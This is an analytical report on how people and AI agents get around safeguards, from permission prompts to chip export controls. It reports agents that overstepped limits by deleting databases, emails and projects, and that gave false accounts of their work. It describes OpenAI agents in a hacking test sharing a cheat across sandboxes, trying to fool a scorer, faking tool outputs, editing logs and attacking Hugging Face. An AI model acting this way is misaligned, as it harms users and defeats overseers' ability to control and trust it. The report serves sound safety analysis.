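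The higher rejection rate for plans also has explanations unrelated to safety. Users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, which wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. But plans are easier for users to judge, because a developer can compare a plan with what they asked for, whereas they have to work out what a command will do. That is a reason to ask people about plans more and commands less, even if few of the rejected plans would have caused an accident.

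### How users remove the prompts

Many users have cut down the number of prompts they see. Anthropic's figures count different things, so they can't be added together.

| What Anthropic counted | Share | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking | 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
| Ever skipped all prompts, or chose "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Users |
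| Started with all prompts off | 25% | Interactive sessions |

The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow a programming language such as Python to run freely, which is nearly equivalent. If those are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that makes most later prompts avoidable; if they are shares of rule writers, about half did.

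Switching prompts off counts as circumvention here, even though the product offers that option. The 62 per cent figure somewhat overstates circumvention, because clicking "don't ask again" once for a harmless test command puts a user in that group permanently. The 25 per cent figure is more worrying, because nobody approves anything in those sessions. None of the three figures measures the share of commands that ran without review.

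### How supervision changes with experience

Users who give up approval prompts may supervise the agent by interrupting it instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

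Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the comparison has a selection problem. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to let the agent run from the start. Interruptions may also have risen partly because users whose agents never pause for approval have to interrupt them to say anything.

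Most interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works only when the person watching can react before the harm is done. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Turns that long leave plenty of time to notice that a job has gone wrong, but a deletion can be over in seconds.

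The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

The same research covered 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude classified the calls, and judged that 73 per cent had a person involved in some way and that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's registry labels more than half of the tools that change something as irreversible. The two figures are compatible because the registry counts each tool once, while agents spend most of their time reading, searching and making small edits.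 If 0.8 per cent is roughly right, a system that asked for confirmation only before irreversible actions would interrupt about once every 125 actions. People might still read prompts that rare, but it is difficult to recognise irreversible actions beforehand.

### Harm under manual approval and under auto mode

Anthropic has also compared how often serious harm occurred with and without prompts. In May and June 2026 it collected Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database.

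Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those under manual approval contained harm at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those under auto mode. The rate was lower under auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This doesn't prove that replacing prompts with an automated check cuts serious harm by more than half, because the rates cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though both modes were equally dangerous. Auto mode sessions may well attract more flags, since they run longer and contain more actions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged or graded in each mode,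 so readers can't correct for this or calculate a margin of error.

Users also chose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks every tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual approval looks worse than it is because it is used for the riskiest work.

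Counting by session biases the comparison in the opposite direction, against auto mode, because longer sessions have more chances to go wrong. The label "manual" is also imprecise. About half of users had allow rules by June, so some commands in manual sessions probably ran without a prompt, while auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules. The comparison may therefore be partly between auto mode and a prompt system that users had already weakened. That is arguably the right comparison for a company choosing a default, but it is little evidence of how well a prompt works when somebody reads it.

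The result is still useful because the data show no sign of the surge in accidents that some feared would follow from removing prompts. To measure the effect of removing prompts, Anthropic could have randomly assigned new users to one default or the other before making auto mode standard, and counted harm across all their sessions.

### What blocks and gates take from legitimate work

Fewer interruptions save users time. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the earlier default. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans ship about 25 per cent more pull requests, though early adopters may have been more productive already.

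At Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May included at least one denial. Anthropic calls this evidence that the check works, but the denials could equally be false alarms. At the false positive rate Anthropic measured in March, 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10 per cent chance of a mistaken denial even if the agent did nothing wrong. Gusto's engineer said the denials he had seen made sense, which is some evidence against that reading, but he is only one satisfied customer, and his account comes from Anthropic's own publicity.

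The customers' exceptions are more informative than their praise, because nobody needs to advertise an exception. Two customers kept a confirmation step for actions that affect other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code himself before they go out. A manager at the health company Garner set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

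A gate can also cause problems when it works as designed. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes building a gate to slow down the agents that wrote code for a live music app. Every proposed change needed a permit file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence that the tests had passed. Agents skipped, broke or went around the requirement nine times. At one stage the checks contradicted each other and nobody could submit anything.

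The agents eventually complied and completed the paperwork, but their code was broken. The tests cited as evidence had passed while a page was loading, and the page crashed once it had loaded. The whole app went blank during a concert that its users were following live. Undoing the change through the normal route would have taken about ten minutes of permits and tests, so Meiklejohn bypassed the gate and restored the earlier version directly on the hosting service.

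The permit was an ordeal in Nichols and Zeckhauser's sense, and it predictably failed because filling in forms doesn't deter an agent. It did slow down the one person who urgently needed to act. Emergency access reserved for people would have avoided that delay while keeping the gate. Meiklejohn in effect had such access, because he could still use the hosting account.

### Reports of agents that damaged or leaked files

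Company records are weakest on failures, because users may never report them. Public complaints fill some of the gap. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents mishandling files. Most came from GitHub's public issue lists, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 products, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers left out cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

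Of the 290, 158 describe harm that happened, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point to a weakness. One report can have several causes.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Agent took an action that didn't match the user's intent | 130 |
| Agent didn't follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| Agent followed an attacker's instruction | 21 |
| A rule, filter or sandbox failed to protect the files | 147 |
| The product's fixed policy was too loose or too strict | 130 |
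| User had switched prompts off | 80 |
| Prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

Switched-off prompts contributed to 28 per cent of the reports and uninformative prompts to 11 per cent. Comparing the 28 per cent with the 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts doesn't show whether switching them off makes a difference. The reports span two years and many products, and people who turned off a safeguard may be slower to complain in public about what followed. The counts show which failures occur, but they can't be used to calculate the risk of any one setting because nobody knows how many sessions there were in total.

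The 31 reports of uninformative prompts are the real-world counterpart of the invoice experiment, in which people approved far fewer unsafe requests when the screen explained their consequences. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, and a user can read the prompt carefully without learning what that is.

Failures of rules and filters were more common than either problem with prompts. In 77 reports, a restriction on the agent's own file tools didn't cover shell commands, so the agent could use those to get the blocked result. In 52, a filter judged a command by its wording and missed its effect. Sandboxes also blocked legitimate tests and builds. Products offered to rerun the failed commands outside the sandbox, and the repeated offers led some users to turn it off. One Cursor user disabled a protection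 against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. An exception that expired after the clean-up, as Chrome's certificate exceptions do after a week, would have limited the damage.

Of the cases where the outcome is known, 31 per cent were easy to repair, 29 per cent took substantial effort and 40 per cent could not be fully repaired. Of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent and gave a false account of what it had done in 11 per cent.

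Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also lists what each command altered, so the agent can inspect and reverse its own work. It asks the user before an agent reads a secret, because reading can't be reversed. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but they stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users faced fewer interruptions.

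This replaces many small confirmations with one large one at the end. It protects the original files well, but somebody still has to review the final list, and participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's study accepted nearly half of the wrong answers when they judged only finished work.

### What developers say they approve

Interviews can show why people approve or refuse, which usage records and complaints do not. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

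| Request or circumstance | Stated response | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access has a clear limit | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Action doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
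| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

These answers are sensible and resemble the cost formula. People say they care about how much damage an action could do and whether it matches their request. Some interviewees also counted on backups. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should state whether the action can be undone and how.

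People's accounts of their own attention are less consistent. In answer to one question, 70.1 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions, but in answer to another, only 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, while 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. One third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with a deadline three hours away, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

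Users appear to be even laxer in practice than in what they say. In the survey, 22.4 per cent said they refuse blanket permissions and want to decide each time, whereas 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point given blanket permission for shell commands or skipped prompts altogether. Part of the gap may reflect who answered the survey, since it drew volunteers from professional contacts and social media, more than half of them in Sweden and Brazil, and they used various tools. But people who volunteer for a study of permissions are probably more interested in them than the average user, which would make the true gap wider.

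Trust isn't closely related to these habits either. Most respondents (62.6 per cent) had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee trusted the tool but added that "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Several relied on a sandbox or an employer's controls, so they were trusting those safeguards more than the agent. Approvals can also come from habit or time pressure, so Salerno and colleagues argue that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

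Many people combined several forms of supervision. About 69 per cent interrupted or redirected an agent while it worked, half set limits beforehand, half checked the result afterwards, and 40 per cent often let it run with little monitoring. They watched more closely when the work was important or risky and less closely once an agent had been reliable. This policy is reasonable for frequent small errors but poor for rare disasters, because an event that happens once in a thousand sessions will probably not occur in the first hundred.

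Refusals also caused confusion. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and used another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected those refusals. Someone who denies access to a password file may object only to opening that file, or to anything that requires the password, and a "deny" button doesn't distinguish the two. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent also altered other projects, which its permissions allowed but the request didn't cover.

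### Choices about personal data

Developers know what a file or a command is, but other users may not. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a broader group of 205 Americans, who imagined training a personal assistant for tasks such as booking travel or filing taxes. For each piece of data the assistant requested, participants could share it or refuse, either always or just once. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need. Participants saw a warning on every question that this might happen.

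All but 3 per cent of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. Participants had picked out the data they thought each task required. They shared unnecessary items about 78 per cent of the time when they had wrongly judged them necessary, and about 38 per cent of the time when they had correctly judged them unnecessary. The first figure reflects a misunderstanding that a better explanation might correct. The second is harder to explain, though some people may not have minded sharing the data.

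People were much more guarded with sensitive details, sometimes so much so that the assistant could not complete the task. They withheld a child's name 65 per cent of the time and passport information 54 per cent. "Always share" answers ranged from 56 per cent for entertainment to 22 per cent for finance. Within travel, people gave the assistant standing access to a calendar far more readily than to stored documents such as passport scans, so a single permission for "travel" would suit few of them.

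People made these choices about imaginary requests, after questions meant to make them think about privacy. They might share more when hurrying to book a real flight, and less when looking at their own bank details.

Wu and colleagues used the answers to train a model that predicts what a person will choose, and it was right 85.1 per cent of the time. Such a model could remove many prompts, but it would learn people's habits as well as their wishes. Salerno and colleagues' objection to counting past approvals applies here too. If someone shares data only because they wrongly think the task needs it, correctly predicting that they will share it again does not help them.

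### An instruction to wait for approval

A single incident can show how a safeguard fails but not how often, because nobody counts the times the same design worked, and the cases that become famous are unusual.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) quotes the rest of her instruction: "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages from her main inbox. Willison (2026) describes screenshots that show Yue repeatedly messaging the agent while it kept deleting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

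According to Dataconomy, the larger inbox triggered a process that removed the instruction. Zhong and colleagues found the same fault in 28 of their reports, where software condensed a long session and dropped the user's rule. The confirmation Yue believed she had was a sentence in a conversation. That sentence and her messages telling the agent to stop were only warnings to the agent. A permission rule on the deletion tool would have stayed in force however long the session became.

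The agent's weeks of good behaviour were misleading because the test never reached the length at which the instruction disappeared. Anyone who tries an agent on a small copy of their data could make the same mistake. The news accounts all rest on Yue's own posts, and the story spread mainly because of her job, so we can't use it to estimate how many other people have lost email this way.

### Delayed deletion at Railway

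A coding agent at PocketOS bypassed Railway's 48-hour delay and deleted the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), so no user could have interrupted it in time. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

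Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It had judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The access token it found was the broadest of four kinds, valid for the customer's whole account, because Railway's set-up process made that kind the easiest to create. Deleting the database also hid its backups from the customer. Early coverage described months of data as lost, but Railway recovered everything in the deleted database from separate copies it keeps at another site in case of fire or hardware failure.

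Railway has extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and now also delays the removal of backups. The delay gives customers a defence that doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt or on the agent's judgement, and it applies equally to agents, scripts and tired employees.

The value of a deletion delay depends on how quickly somebody notices the loss. A car rental business knows within minutes that its bookings have gone. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users noticed the damage at once in 83 per cent of the cases where the timing is known, later in 10 per cent and not at all in 8 per cent. People can't report what they never discover, so the true share of late discoveries is probably higher. An archive that a company opens twice a year would need a much longer delay. The delay also hinders customers who have good reason to destroy data immediately, and it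 can't help when an agent leaks data instead of deleting it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, during a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, describes about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, working on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym.

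The sandboxes could all reach one internal service, and an agent that had found its task unsolvable used the service to leave a message for others. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. Four hours after the first message, they had a general way to cheat on the test, but they wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would disqualify them for using it. Much of what they did next was aimed at learning how the scorer worked so they could trick it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and this was the goal they cited most often in their written reasoning.

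A sandbox is supposed to be the hard block in the system, and each of these sandboxes did restrict the agent inside it. Together they failed because a permitted connection let one agent's discovery reach all the others. Once one agent has found a way past a safeguard, the others can get past it with less effort, as happens when somebody publishes a jailbreak. Designers won't see this problem if they test a sandbox with a single agent.

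The attack also took days, but OpenAI didn't know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Slowing an agent down gives people time to stop it only if someone is monitoring it, and monitoring requires records that the agents can't alter. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked tool outputs, all of them obvious trials, and agents edited some logs they could reach. The investigators saw no successful change to the transcripts they relied on.

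The investigation covered only one week and did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the remarks above about sandboxes and monitoring go further than its findings. Critics in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI could redact the report, and that the investigators had to analyse the transcripts with a model that had taken part in the attack. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

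The setting was also far from ordinary use. The agents were told to hack, and according to the same discussion, the report estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs couldn't be broken in the intended way. An agent that books travel isn't told to hack or given targets it can't break. The case is therefore better evidence of what capable agents can do to a sandbox under pressure than of how often they try.

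### Near misses that auto mode stopped

The public rarely hears about safeguards that work, but Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which a safeguard called auto mode stopped Claude. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, it set out to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the third, an employee had asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account. After being stopped, Claude found a safer way or asked the user.

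The failed upload is a clear example of harmful displacement. The agent's first attempt failed, though nothing had forbidden it, and its substitute would have done far more damage than the original action could have.

Anthropic selected these cases, and a near miss has no outcome to measure. The employee who wanted read-only access might well have spotted the wrong role in a permission prompt, or might have clicked "yes", as people do 97 per cent of the time. The company's March test on real overreaches is better evidence of reliability because it included the failures. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

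## What happened when chips and model access were restricted

To measure displacement, researchers need data on both the restricted activity and its substitutes, and a rule that took effect in some places but not others. Economists call this situation a natural experiment because the rule divides people into groups much as a trial would, though nobody designed it for research.

Suppose a state blocks a website, and weekly visits from that state fall from 100 to 60, while visits from states without the rule fall from 100 to 90. If all the states would otherwise have followed the same trend, the rule caused a fall of about 30 visits. If visits to a rival site rise by 20 more in the state with the rule than elsewhere, about two thirds of those 30 visits moved there.

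Restrictions on AI rarely leave a similar unrestricted group for comparison. An AI company usually changes access for all its customers at once, and US limits on chip exports to China apply to the whole country. The best-measured case of online displacement comes from laws requiring adult websites to check visitors' ages.

### Age checks on adult websites

Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring adult sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking all users, including adults, in nearly all of those states. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, continued without checks, relying on the difficulty of enforcing state law against foreign companies. Because the laws left one major site blocked and two open, their effects provide little evidence of how many adults would agree to show identification.

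Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from 2022 to 2024 for a changing panel of about 550,000 American internet users. Many people got around the block with a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. The researchers could still count those visits because the recording software ran on each person's device and the panel's operator had the household's location on file.

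| What happened to 100 hours at the top 25 adult sites | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed at sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued at restricted sites through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| Ended | 10 |

Of the 50 hours that the restrictions applied to, 60 per cent continued through circumvention, 20 per cent moved to open sites and 20 per cent ended. The largest gap was in coverage, since the restrictions did not apply to half of the original activity. If every large site had blocked its visitors and people had used VPNs at the same rate, 60 of the 100 hours would have continued. The users who moved to open sites would have had no easy alternative, so between 20 and 40 hours would have ended instead of 10, depending on how many of those users also turned to a VPN.

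The data don't record VPN use directly. Brown and colleagues inferred it from visits by residents of a state to sites that were blocked there. Some of the panel's geographic areas cross state lines, and the researchers assigned each one to the state where most of its people lived. A few apparent VPN users may therefore have lived across the border, where no block applied. The panel also excludes private browsing and includes only adults, although the laws aim to protect children.

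The researchers found little support for the common fear that people would move to obscure sites, where content might be worse. They could observe more than 200,000 adult sites and saw no meaningful move to those outside the top 25. The effects held steady for several weeks.

Search data show the same pattern less exactly. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared states that had passed age-verification laws with a weighted mix of states that hadn't. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site had fallen by 51 per cent, while searches for a large non-compliant site had risen by 48.1 per cent and those for VPNs by 23.6 per cent. These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the amount of activity that ended. Google also locates searchers by their internet connection, so VPN users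 may disappear from their own state's figures, making the fall look larger than it was.

Phoenix Center (2025) found that the rise in American VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks, while searches for free alternative sites showed no decline. VPN use may not have fallen along with the searches, because someone who has installed a VPN has no reason to look for one again.

Britain made age checks compulsory in July 2025. Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage* reports estimates by Ofcom, the communications regulator, that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 to 1.5 million by mid-August and then fell to about 900,000 in November, still about 250,000 above the starting level. According to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*, Pornhub's figure could not be verified, but Google searches for the site had fallen by almost half.

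British results for children look better than American results for adults. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026), a law firm's summary of Ofcom's work, reports that 8 per cent of the children studied tried to reach pornography services. Half of those reached only sites with age checks, and many visits were extremely brief. This fits the expectation that friction works best on people with weak motives. But some sites without checks gained visitors, and Ofcom has opened 23 investigations covering 88 services. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* mainly covers the first six months and describes its findings as early.

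Circumvention can also lead governments to restrict more than they first intended. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns of pressure to ban VPNs, block privacy networks and limit which operating systems people may install. Companies use VPNs to connect their employees to internal systems, so a VPN ban would also block legitimate work unrelated to the original problem.

### What carries over to AI services

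People can switch chatbots as easily as websites, and some providers will always be outside a given country's reach. For AI too, the first thing to measure is probably how much of the activity happens where the rule doesn't apply.

The percentages themselves don't apply to AI models. Two free video sites are close substitutes, but a weaker model may fail at the task somebody wanted the stronger one for. A VPN hides only a location, so it wouldn't defeat a check of the account holder's identity. Most of the people in the American panel were doing something legal for adults. Their willingness to change sites is weak evidence of how someone planning a cyberattack would behave, since that person may be much more persistent and need to succeed only once.

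### A paywall and a block on Grok

In January 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of women and children to make them appear undressed or in revealing clothes. X first allowed only paying subscribers to request images through Grok's public replies. Less than a week later, it announced a block for all users, including subscribers, on edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

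The paywall added friction by charging a modest fee, which stopped casual users of every kind but let determined abusers continue. However, a subscription ties an account to a means of payment, which may deter people who fear being identified.

The block filtered requests by content, so it could stop an abusive subscriber while allowing a harmless edit. It may also refuse an adult who wants to edit a beach photograph of themselves, and it may miss some abusive requests. The block is still the better fit here because the person harmed by the image never agreed to the risk.

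Neither step covered every route at first. After the paywall took effect, people without a subscription could still edit images in Grok's separate app. Measuring how much abuse ended would require counting abusive images on X, in the app and in rival tools before and after each change. The two steps came only days apart, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Withholding a model or checking who uses it

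Anthropic chose a stricter limit for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had found unusually good at exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own products. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier points out that the capability didn't stay scarce for long. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, was comparable. The company Aisle also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models.

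Reproducing published results is easier than discovering the flaws, because the searcher knows there is something to find. Schneier also suspects that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity for a general release, in which case safety was only part of the reason for withholding the model. The selected companies did benefit. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which it then fixed.

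OpenAI's identity check for "trusted defenders" is a middle option between withholding a model and releasing it. Anyone can apply, and the company can later withdraw access from someone who misuses it. Suppose 1,000 defenders and ten attackers want a model. A company that picks 50 defenders itself may keep out all the attackers. An identity check might admit 900 defenders and one attacker with a borrowed identity. The check is the better choice if the extra 850 defenders prevent more harm than that attacker does. This is more likely if they include maintainers of small, widely used programs whom no AI company would think to invite. The choice depends most on how many attackers pass such checks, and there is no public measurement of that.

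### How long a block keeps a capability scarce

Any limit on a closed model is much less effective once people can download an equally capable one. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

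These lags give a rough limit on what a block can achieve.

| Case | General abilities | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| All closed developers limit the capability from the day it appears | About 3 months | 6 to 7 months |
| They limit it two months after release | About 1 month | 4 to 5 months |
| One developer limits it, and a rival releases an equal model a month later | 1 month | 1 month |

The last row resembles what happened with Mythos. A competitor can release a closed model with similar capabilities long before a downloadable model catches up, so one company's decision to restrict access gains less time than the downloadable model's lag suggests.

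The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Defenders may have more time than estimated, because benchmark scores may overstate what downloadable models can do, and large ones need expensive hardware to run. If a company withholds a model well ahead of anything publicly released, its lead also adds to the lag. But a downloadable model might acquire a particular dangerous skill sooner than a lag measured across many tests would suggest. Restricting access to a stronger model might itself lengthen the lag, because developers can train weaker models on its answers.

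A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it to fix flaws. The 271 flaws fixed in Firefox will stay fixed after attackers get a model that could have found them. The same delay helps much less against a danger that nobody can fix in the meantime.

### Export limits on AI chips

The largest attempt to restrict AI capability targets hardware. In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of chips above certain performance thresholds, and it tightened the rules a year later. The rules are a hard block for sellers, but Chinese buyers have found more expensive ways around them.

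Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, legally redesigned its products to stay within the limits. The 2022 rule took into account how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia sold China the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The later H800 was a similar version of the H100. After the 2023 rule restricted both chips, Nvidia designed the slower H20. A threshold therefore works partly by slowing buyers down, because they can still buy a product just below it.

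Chinese laboratories adapted their methods to those chips. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) describes training on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word. The company also wrote software to work around the slower links. The hardware limits gave DeepSeek a reason to do this, but every developer gains from cheaper training, so the export rules don't fully explain these methods.

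Other chips arrived illegally. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of tighter controls by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. That figure is the median of a Center for a New American Security estimate that ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so the true number could be less than a tenth of the one people usually quote. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

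More chips may have leaked through front companies than through the smuggling of Nvidia chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used such companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. That is about 14 times the smuggling estimate for 2024, though the two figures cover different kinds of chip and perhaps different periods.

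Chinese companies can also rent chips in another country without moving any hardware. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department responded with rules on remote access. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Some buyers' workarounds have therefore added compliance work for others in the same region. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance.

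Restrictions have only partly blocked Nvidia's chip sales to China. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. The US government still allows sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, but Nvidia has stopped making it.

The three-month lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence that export limits have not kept capable models out of Chinese hands for long. It does not prove that the limits failed, because nobody knows how far along Chinese laboratories would be with unrestricted chips. The lag also reflects only finished models, and a shortage of chips may affect other things, such as how many customers a company can serve or how many agents it can run at once.

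### Four ways to build a limit into a chip

Export rules apply when a chip is sold, and several proposals would have the chip itself enforce a limit after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and rated how close each is to being used.

| Design | Who can override it | Result of a false trigger | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
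| Throttle | The maker, by changing the chip's software | Legitimate work runs slower | Nvidia's mining limiter and chips with slower links |
| Location check | The owner, unless a law or contract requires it | An inquiry, while the chip keeps working | Nvidia software on more than 100,000 chips |
| Expiring licence | Whoever signs the renewals | The chip almost stops until renewal | Commercial licences for extra features, but no system built for AI governance |
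| Remote shut-off | Whoever controls the signal | The chip stops, in some designs for good | Detailed designs only |

Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining is the best test of a throttle so far. In 2021 gamers couldn't find graphics cards because Ether miners were buying them. That February, Nvidia launched its RTX 3060 card with a limiter that recognised Ether mining and roughly halved the mining speed. In March the company released a test version of its software that removed the limit in some configurations. It introduced a revised limiter in May, and a year later the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed.

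The limiter lasted about 15 months from its first launch, though it lapsed early on and gradually weakened. That covered most of the time that mattered, since Ethereum, the network behind Ether, ended mining in September 2022. Halving the speed only had to make the card a poor investment, not stop miners from using it. But miners could buy unrestricted older cards or Nvidia's separate mining products, so the speed on one card doesn't show how much total mining fell.

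One proposal that Ansari reviews would throttle large AI training runs by limiting communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Chips with this limit don't yet exist, and technical progress may make it less effective before they do. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area further.

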